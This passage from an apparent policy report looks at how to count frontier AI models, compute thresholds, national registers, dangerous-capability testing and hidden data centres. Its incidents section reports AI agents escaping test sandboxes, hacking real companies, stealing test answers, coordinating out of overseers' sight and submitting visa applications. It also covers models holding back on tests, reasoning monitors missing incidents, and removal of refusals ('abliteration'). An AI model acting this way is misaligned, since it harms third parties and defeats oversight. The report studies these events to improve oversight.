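| Probably above 10^25 FLOP, reasoning models separate | the six above, o1 and o3 | 8 |
| Smaller versions included | the eight above, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini | at least 11 |

The third row assumes that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks they came from a model at least as capable but doesn't know which one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, as a single model. The same rule would remove o1 and o3 from OpenAI's total.

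Even the second row is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so Epoch AI inferred most of these figures from test scores. When Epoch tried the method on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that size, GPT-4 Turbo's true compute could be right on the 10^25 line, or GPT-4.5's could be above 10^26.

The best rule for counting models depends on the question. Counting base models shows how many organizations can carry out a frontier training run. An investigator tracing a harmful incident needs to know the exact version, because later training can change which requests a model refuses. Product names don't help much with either. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, lists GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 among the releases of July 2026, but the version numbers don't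 show which came from new base models.

The size cut-off affects the count even more. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a European Commission guideline that defines a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it lists above 10^25.

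### The lists that exist

Epoch AI's full database has more than 3,700 models, going back to 1950. Epoch AI says it runs an automated search for new releases every week, and staff add other models from papers and news reports. For the list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, staff also checked leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models.

The 33 models come from 12 developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from these three companies. The data are best for developers that publish the size of their models and training data, such as Meta and Nvidia. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it.

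The list is also far out of date. It lacks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at the top of its capabilities index in November 2026. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. That date is less than a month away, and there is too little public information to check the forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, it would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but developers have also become more secretive. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says Epoch AI has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

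Governments can require developers to report what Epoch AI has to guess. The four main laws ask for different things.

| List | Threshold | Who must file | What is public | Entries now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | 10^25 FLOP | nobody | everything | 33, up to mid-2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | the model's provider | a list, without trade secrets | apparently not yet published |
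| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | the developer | a report on each new model, and large developers' safety plans | no central list |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | the developer | safety plans | none, since it is due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| China's register | services that could sway or mobilize the public, whatever their size | the service's provider | service names and filing numbers | 868 services and 530 applications at the end of April 2026 |

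The EU's rule comes closest to a census. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with "systemic risk", the law's term for the most dangerous class. Providers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong on the list, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

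The Commission probably has a working version of this list. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that on 24 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal questions to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. But the public can't see which providers received them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission wouldn't tell a journalist in September which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

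Its coverage depends on providers filing honestly. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fines give providers a strong reason to file, but training compute is hard to check from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing threshold rules rely on self-reported figures. Three civil society groups asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify them (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

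Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish a report on their own websites for each frontier model, before or at its release. A researcher could collect these reports to list the released models above 10^26 FLOP. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which keeps the individual reports confidential. New York's law is similar and will have its own office to receive incident reports. Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree.

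China has by far the longest official list. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services completed national filing, and local offices registered 435 applications built on models already filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert gives totals of 796 filings and 481 registrations at the end of February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 72 and 49 for March and April. At the average pace of those four months, the number of filed services would have passed 1,000 in September.

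Live products must display the model's name and filing number, so users can notice when one is missing. Merits & Tree reports that Chinese regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. The register had about a tenth as many entries in April, so most of these products can't have been on it, though many may have been small tools that didn't need to file.

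Even a complete Chinese register would list services rather than models. Two services could use the same model, and a low-risk shopping assistant might have to file while a powerful model with no public users would not. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that providers also have to file their algorithms with the national regulator. Neither filing depends on training compute, so readers could find China's frontier models on the register only if they already knew which ones to look for.

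### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

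The employees don't say how many such models there are or how far ahead they are, but their accounts suggest that the public lists are missing the models that matter most. An incomplete survey of the asteroids still covered most of the danger because the largest were the easiest to find, whereas the most capable AI models may be the last to appear on a list, if they appear at all.

A rough estimate of the number missing needs only two figures:

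finished but unreleased models = models finished per year × average years before release.

Suppose five developers each finish four models a year and release them after three months on average. Five models are then missing from the public lists at any time. If the wait grows to nine months, the number rises to fifteen. If developers stop releasing their strongest models altogether, it goes up every year until they retire the old ones. (All of these numbers are invented, because no public source gives the real ones.)

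The filing laws only partly cover internal models. The EU's two-week deadline runs from training rather than release, so the Commission might learn about a model before customers do. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU law has exceptions for internal deployment, and a developer that never sells a model may not have to report it. China's rules apply to services for the public. California goes furthest by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developer decides how to make the assessment, though, and the public doesn't see the summary.

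A short confidential form could fill much of this gap. For each large training run, the developer would report the finish date, the computing power used and whether the result was a new base model. For each model used internally, the developer would report when that use began, roughly how much computing power it takes up and whether the model is used for AI research. Officials could then calculate how long companies use their models before releasing them and whether that time is growing. The American rule, never finalized, covered training plans, but the dates of internal use would show more directly how much stronger the companies' own tools are than everyone else's.

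The compute threshold for the return would have to be fairly high. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about its power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two hours. A twentieth of them could do it in under two days, so a return with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might consist mostly of routine experiments. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, half of OpenAI's chips would need about 17 days for each run and could finish at most 21 a year, which is few enough for an official to read about each one.

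Raising the threshold makes it easier to miss models that developers improved after their main training using little extra compute. The return should also include any model that a company's staff use instead of its best public model, whatever its training compute.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models want people to know about them, so an analyst can count the releases by watching the main download sites and the developers' announcements. But no one can count the running copies, because the machines running them don't need to contact the developer or anyone else. Download counts don't give the number either, since a downloaded file can be copied to a thousand machines or never run at all.

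A closed model has far fewer operators than an open one. Its developer runs it, often on rented chips, and some cloud companies run it for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power might be about a quarter higher if it included what Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Regulators could get a nearly complete list of operators from the developers' contracts.

The difference matters for a dispute in Washington. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk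 and warn that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Three well-known companies show that the practice exists but not how common it is. A random survey of American companies could estimate that well enough, at far lower cost than a census. Enforcing the proposed ban would require a list only of federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure, who could be made to declare which models they use. Those declarations might still be incomplete if a contractor doesn't know which model is inside software it bought.

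Modified versions of models are even harder to count, because useful changes can be cheap. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models that its developers trained with up to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They also changed the values of an earlier model with only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which took 49 chip-hours on several Nvidia B200 chips and probably cost a few hundred dollars. That work included a 15-minute trial, on eight chips, of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests.

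Thousands of people could make changes like these, and no compute threshold would catch them. Epoch AI leaves variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B out of its count for a similar reason, and expects EU regulation to leave them out too unless they significantly change the risk. That keeps the list short, but a version with its refusals removed could be far more dangerous than the original and would still be listed under the same entry. Officials can realistically count open-weight base models and watch the most popular modified versions. For the rest, they should assume that if people can remove something from a released model on a modest budget, someone already has.

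### What a full list would settle

A full list of models would show how many developers are near the frontier. On Epoch AI's list, 12 developers had a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Only five (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had one estimated to use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest, and Meta's was still in training. Just two had one estimated above 10^26. Epoch AI says the same five developers probably have the most computing power, though not necessarily the best models. The number matters because a treaty among the governments of five companies would be much easier to negotiate than one among the governments of twelve. Existing lists come close to giving this number for companies that publicize their models, and a confidential survey would show whether any other developers have joined them.

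The same return would help measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI describes models like DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality", but that comparison is with public models. If open-weight models trail public models by six months, and public models trail internal ones by four, then open-weight models are ten months behind the real frontier. A government using the six-month figure would underestimate how long it has to prepare before abilities seen inside a leading company become available to everyone.

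Working out these gaps takes more than dates and names, because someone also has to judge when one model has caught up with another. Training compute used to be a fairly good guide. Epoch AI's method for inferring compute from test scores works only because the two are related, and its typical error, a factor of 2.2, is small next to the 46-fold range of the estimates on its list. Its 90% interval includes errors of up to a factor of five. Compute can therefore distinguish two models of the same generation if one was trained with ten times as much as the other, but often not if it was trained with only twice as much.

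Some models still fit badly. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model that had taken 4.6 × 10^24. GPT-4.5 has the highest estimate of any OpenAI model on the list, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing, and Epoch AI considers the later GPT-4.1 better. Epoch AI didn't apply its method to reasoning models such as o1, because part of their performance comes from the extra computing they do while answering.

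Developers can also use this gap to keep a model of frontier ability below a threshold. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. The EU's threshold doesn't count the computing a finished model does to answer questions.

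A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because a new model can match an old one on the list with too little training compute to be added itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Epoch AI's list, that would leave only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, plus any of the eight models with no numerical estimate that turn out to be large enough. The shorter list would be easier to manage, but the smaller models dropped could include some that are newer and more capable than those that remain. Regulators might accept that, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

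Compute thresholds work worst for specialized models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to place ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, in the most dangerous class of models because of its capabilities. The law allows this, but according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to writing the criteria for such decisions. Training compute can still trigger filing, but deciding which filed models deserve the most attention requires test results.

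## Dangerous capabilities: what a full table of thresholds and test results would show

Capability thresholds are easy to count because each one is a passage in a company's published safety policy, and one person could read them all in a few weeks. Test results would fit in a table with a row for each model and a column for each hazard, though many cells would be empty. No table could cover everything a model can do, because that depends on which tools the model has, how skilfully people prompt it, how long they let it work, and whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

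### What the thresholds cover

METR already keeps something close to a census of thresholds. Its *Published company policies* collects AI companies' safety policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, compares them. The policies share much of their structure. Companies typically set capability thresholds, promise to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it, and plan some internal and external oversight.

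The thresholds themselves are harder to compare. The table paraphrases the level at which three companies' policies called for stronger safeguards in spring 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | significantly helps a group with few resources, making it much more able to cause mass casualties |
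| Cyber | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits serious flaws by itself | no formal threshold | cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |
| AI research | helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | fully automates the job of an entry-level remote researcher | makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

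The three companies' thresholds are most similar on biology, where all of them ask whether a model helps people who lack expertise or resources. Even there, OpenAI measured the help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold while adding little to what people could already get elsewhere in 2025.

The cyber thresholds measure different things. A model that cuts the cost of employing expert hackers by 90%, but still needs them, would cross Google's threshold and might not cross OpenAI's. The AI-research thresholds also measure different things. A company could automate an entry-level job, but its research might not speed up much if its researchers are mostly waiting for computing power.

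Companies also rewrite these policies often, and METR's index now lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's. METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic, unlike most companies, rely heavily on benchmark scores, and that Nvidia and Cohere don't focus only on catastrophic risks. Benchmark scores are easy to enter in a table and check, but most of the thresholds above require someone, usually an employee of the developer, to judge whether help was "significant" or progress "substantial".

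### Sixty cells

A table covering 15 leading models and four hazards would have 60 cells. The hazards are biology, cyber, AI research, and loss of control (whether a model would evade people's oversight). In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded seven companies and found that only three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If the same share of the 60 cells had a real result today, about 26 would be full and 34 empty.

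The share has probably risen since then, because California now requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a frontier model. But a summary can fill a cell in the table without giving enough detail to compare it with another entry. A reader needs to know the exact version of each model, the test, the tools and time the model had, who ran the test, and whether the developer had switched off the usual safeguards.

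Even one company's results are hard to compare over time. Anthropic began its cyber tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, using a set of 40 hacking challenges called Cybench. By the time of Claude Mythos 5, it was also testing whether a model can find previously unknown flaws. Developers have to make tests harder as models improve, so the scores for successive models rarely all measure the same thing.

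Outside testers fill some of the table's cells. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation is voluntary for developers.

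The public may not see what those officials find, or even how they test the models. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models so that Congress could use it to write a law. The testers' independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

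### What it would cost to fill the table

Irregular is a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an assessment before release usually takes at least thousands of simulations, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish it.

Staff time is harder to estimate. The nearest public figure comes from METR, where one staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. This tested safeguards rather than a model's abilities, but the work is similar enough for a rough estimate. The table assumes staff cost $200 an hour and work 40 hours a week. The team sizes, numbers of runs and prices per run are invented.

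| | Staff per cell | Runs per cell | Cost per cell | Cost of 60 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 person for 3 weeks | 1,000 at $5 | $29,000 | $1.7 million |
| Medium | 3 people for 3 weeks | 5,000 at $20 | $172,000 | $10 million |
| Heavy | 3 people for 8 weeks | 10,000 at $100 | $1.2 million | $72 million |

The light version might be enough for a standard set of hacking challenges. A biology test could easily need the heavy version, or more, because the most direct test has volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. At the medium rate, filling only the 34 empty cells would cost about $6 million. If developers replaced every model twice a year, keeping all 60 cells current would cost about $20 million a year.

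These sums are small next to what the companies spend on training. Finding testers may be harder than raising the money, since the medium version would need about 22 full-time staff to run two rounds a year, and few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Testers also need access to models before release with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can give them.

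### Why a negative result is weaker evidence

If a model carries out a difficult cyberattack in a test, it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have held back on purpose.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test reveals the ability 60% of the time if the model has it, and wrongly reports it 2% of the time if the model doesn't. After a positive result, the probability is

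0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 97%.

After a negative result, it is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 29%.

The positive result makes it almost certain that the model has the ability, but the negative one still leaves more than a one-in-four chance that it does. This difference in certainty depends mostly on how well the test reveals abilities.

| Chance that the test reveals a real ability | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
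|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 9% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 30% | 94% | 42% |

A second negative result would lower the 29% to 14% if the two tests missed the capability for unrelated reasons, but the reasons are often related. If the model failed because it lacked a tool, or because it recognized the test and held back, running the same test again will probably produce the same result and teach the tester almost nothing.

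Tests with time limits can miss a lot of misbehavior. Irregular found that models that misbehaved in its simulations usually did so after hundreds of turns, so a shorter version would mostly have found no misbehavior.

Positive results are less conclusive about what a model is *willing* to do. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic simulated the circumstances. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in the real world.

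### The 2026 incidents

Those break-ins were part of a series that began with OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test they were taking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. No log search uncovered the break-in, which Hugging Face's own security team had detected and begun containing before OpenAI's disclosure, according to ComplexDiscovery.

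Anthropic found its first cases by searching. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing all 141,006 cyber test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal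 research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had altered a company's internal systems. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved much like other companies' models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September. Irregular, which also ran those tests, told Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that all the relevant developers had been notified in late July, so Google may have known seven weeks before the public did.

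The full search of past logs was the exception, and it happened only because OpenAI had made its own case public. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found dated from April and might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The incidents also show that a table of results can miss something important even when every cell is filled. Anthropic had tested these models' hacking skills and audited their behaviour before release, but the audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution inside the permitted area, so the table would have had no column for that result.

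The incidents were also hard to catch because they were rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 5,000 test runs would have an 81% chance of showing nothing. Irregular likewise says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

### How complete a log search can be

Finding something this rare calls for checking all the logs. If Anthropic had checked a random 10,000 of its 141,006 runs, it would have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six and about a one in 800 chance of catching all three incidents.

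Anthropic's first search missed one incident because its list of runs with internet access was incomplete. Staff discovered the missing runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

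That result is reassuring about the logs, but the search may have missed incidents. It found all four known incidents again, which doesn't prove much, since a search that catches only half of such cases would do so one time in 16. The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the model. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

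Hacking tests are also hard to review because the logs are full of attacks that the model was supposed to make. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of these legitimate attacks. The US standards agency NIST found it useful to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which flag anything that might matter, and then weed out the false alarms. It also recommends combining the judgements of several models.

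More cases have emerged since. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and said it was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The submissions may have happened after Anthropic's big search, Anthropic may have judged them less severe than the four break-ins, or the search may have missed them.

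A similar search at every developer would take fairly little work, judging by how quickly Anthropic found its first three cases, and Anthropic has encouraged others to do it. METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its own tests that any agent had hacked a third party. If all developers used the same definition of an incident and reported how many runs they had searched, outsiders could calculate how often models enter real systems during tests. They could also see whether newer models are more likely to stop after identifying a system as real. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued.

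The developers would have to agree on what to count. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and Irregular attributes later disclosures by its other customers to a single faulty exercise. A list of causes would therefore be much shorter than a list of break-ins, and a list of runs would be longer. The searches would cover only logs the developers had kept, and would often miss misbehaviour that leaves no obvious trace, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

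They also wouldn't settle why the models acted as they did. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, after studying the same three incidents more closely, it had concluded that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards carrying on, although the number of break-ins in the logs hadn't changed. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

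### The White House accord's auditors

Six companies may soon have outside auditors who could collect the thresholds and test results. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check this too, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

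The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The accord covers American developers well. Its signatories include all five that were closest to the frontier on Epoch AI's list of large training runs (xAI is now part of SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

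Its content is less suited to filling the table. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and a company could have excellent controls around a model whose abilities nobody has measured properly. Six auditors using their own methods would also produce reports that are hard to compare. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they could agree on one results sheet for every auditor to complete, with the 60 cells and a count of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force has already told developers to report incidents. The task force could collect the sheets as well.

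The auditors' independence will depend on their contracts. When METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review. It did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But METR relied solely on the report for that review. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic had since given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. An auditor with that access could check a company's results against its logs.

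For each negative result, the sheet should also give the auditor's estimate of how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. A test with a 90% chance of revealing the ability and one with a 30% chance can both come back negative, and without the estimate a reader can't tell whether the remaining risk that the model has the ability is 9% or 42%.

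## What a count can say about what has been hidden

If a search for hidden computing sites finds none, there may be none to find, or the search may have had little chance of finding them. Some owners of chips and clusters also have good reasons to stay off a list. Analysts can still estimate how much a census missed, but every method depends on an assumption about how the unlisted chips and clusters differ from the listed ones.

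### Sites on neither list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. The same method, capture-recapture, works with lists. Suppose one team lists 60 large computing sites and another team, working separately, lists 50. Thirty sites appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so if it also found half of all the sites that exist, the total is

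(60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

Together the teams found 80 different sites (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves 20 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 84 and 115.

The estimate is too low if owners who evade one team tend to evade the other. The second team may have found half of the first team's sites only because those sites were easy to find. In the invented example below, 69 sites are easy to find and another 100 have owners who avoid attention. Within each group, a site that one team finds is no more likely than the rest to be on the other team's list.

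| | True number | First team | Second team | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 69 | 50 | 40 | 29 |
| Owner avoids attention | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All sites | 169 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The teams still have lists of 60 and 50 sites with 30 in common, so they estimate 100 sites. The real total is 169, and they have missed 89 sites instead of 20. If they could tell the two groups apart, they could apply the formula to each and get the right answer. But the estimate for the secretive group would depend on a single shared site. If the lists had happened to share two, that estimate would have been 50 instead of 100.

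Analysts can show how much depends on this assumption by writing

sites on neither list = θ × (only on the first × only on the second) / on both = θ × (30 × 20) / 30 = 20θ.

θ is the odds that a site on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that a site not on the first list is on the second. If the lists are unrelated, θ is 1 and 20 sites are missing from both; if θ is 5, 100 are missing. In the table, θ is about 4.5. Analysts can't calculate θ from the two lists alone, so they have to judge it from how the teams searched. A third list would help, but no number of lists would let them count sites that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

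Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the teams use different names for five of the 30 shared sites and nobody notices, the estimate rises to 60 × 50 / 25 = 120.

The public lists of data centres would make a poor pair for this method, because a site that stays out of the news would probably be missing from all of them. FAS reports that Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory all rely on permits, news articles and other open sources, as Epoch AI does. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some sites because they never come up in the news, in rumours or in anyone else's database. Power companies' records and chipmakers' delivery records would make a better pair, because even a hidden site needs electricity and chips.

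Astronomers estimate the coverage of their catalogues in a similar way. If a telescope picks up 100 large near-Earth asteroids and 95 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue's coverage is about 95%. This too can be an overestimate, because asteroids that often pass close to the Earth are easier both to discover and to see again. Astronomers correct for this by simulating asteroids on many orbits and calculating which ones their telescopes would have detected. They can do this because they know what their telescopes can detect, and because an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking for it.

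This method can still give a wrong estimate. Zimmerman reports in *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids* that Harris found a rounding error in his own calculations. Correcting it cut the estimated number of undiscovered asteroids over 1 km from more than 100 to fewer than 40. About 900 had already been found, so the correction alone raised estimated coverage from roughly 90% to 96%.

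The pace of discovery is another clue. Morrison noted that new finds become rarer as an asteroid survey nears completion. But a slowdown in finding computing sites could equally mean that searchers have run out of sites that are easy to find.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret large cluster. It carries out a search that would find such a cluster 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The search finds nothing, so the probability falls to

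(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

If the search would have found the cluster only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%.

| Probability before the search | After a search that catches 80% | After a search that catches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 17% | 43% |

Someone who starts at 50% is still at 17% after the better search finds nothing, which is higher than someone who started at 10% and never searched. An empty search can therefore lower both people's estimates and still leave them disagreeing about a treaty.

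Six searches that each catch 25% of secret clusters would together catch slightly more than one search that catches 80%, but only if they succeed or fail independently. Six satellite passes over a cluster disguised as a warehouse might be no better than one. Adding a different method is usually more useful. If satellites would catch 60% of secret clusters and supply records would catch 50%, and a cluster that escapes one is no more likely to escape the other, the two together would catch 80%.

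A rival who knows the search methods will choose the kind of site those methods are least likely to detect. The government should therefore use the detection rate for the best-hidden site its rival could build, which may be much lower than the rate for sites in general.

Reliable estimates of detection rates are scarce. Epoch AI had to base its rate for chip smuggling partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A government could estimate the rate for computing sites by testing its analysts on a region where the organizers already know every site, preferably including some of the government's own secret facilities. The common view that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW comes from one small test of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.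 Four misses don't show that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that caught 40% of them would still miss all four about one time in eight. The test also doesn't show how well the classifier would find sites whose owners were trying to hide them.

### Declared inventories in arms control

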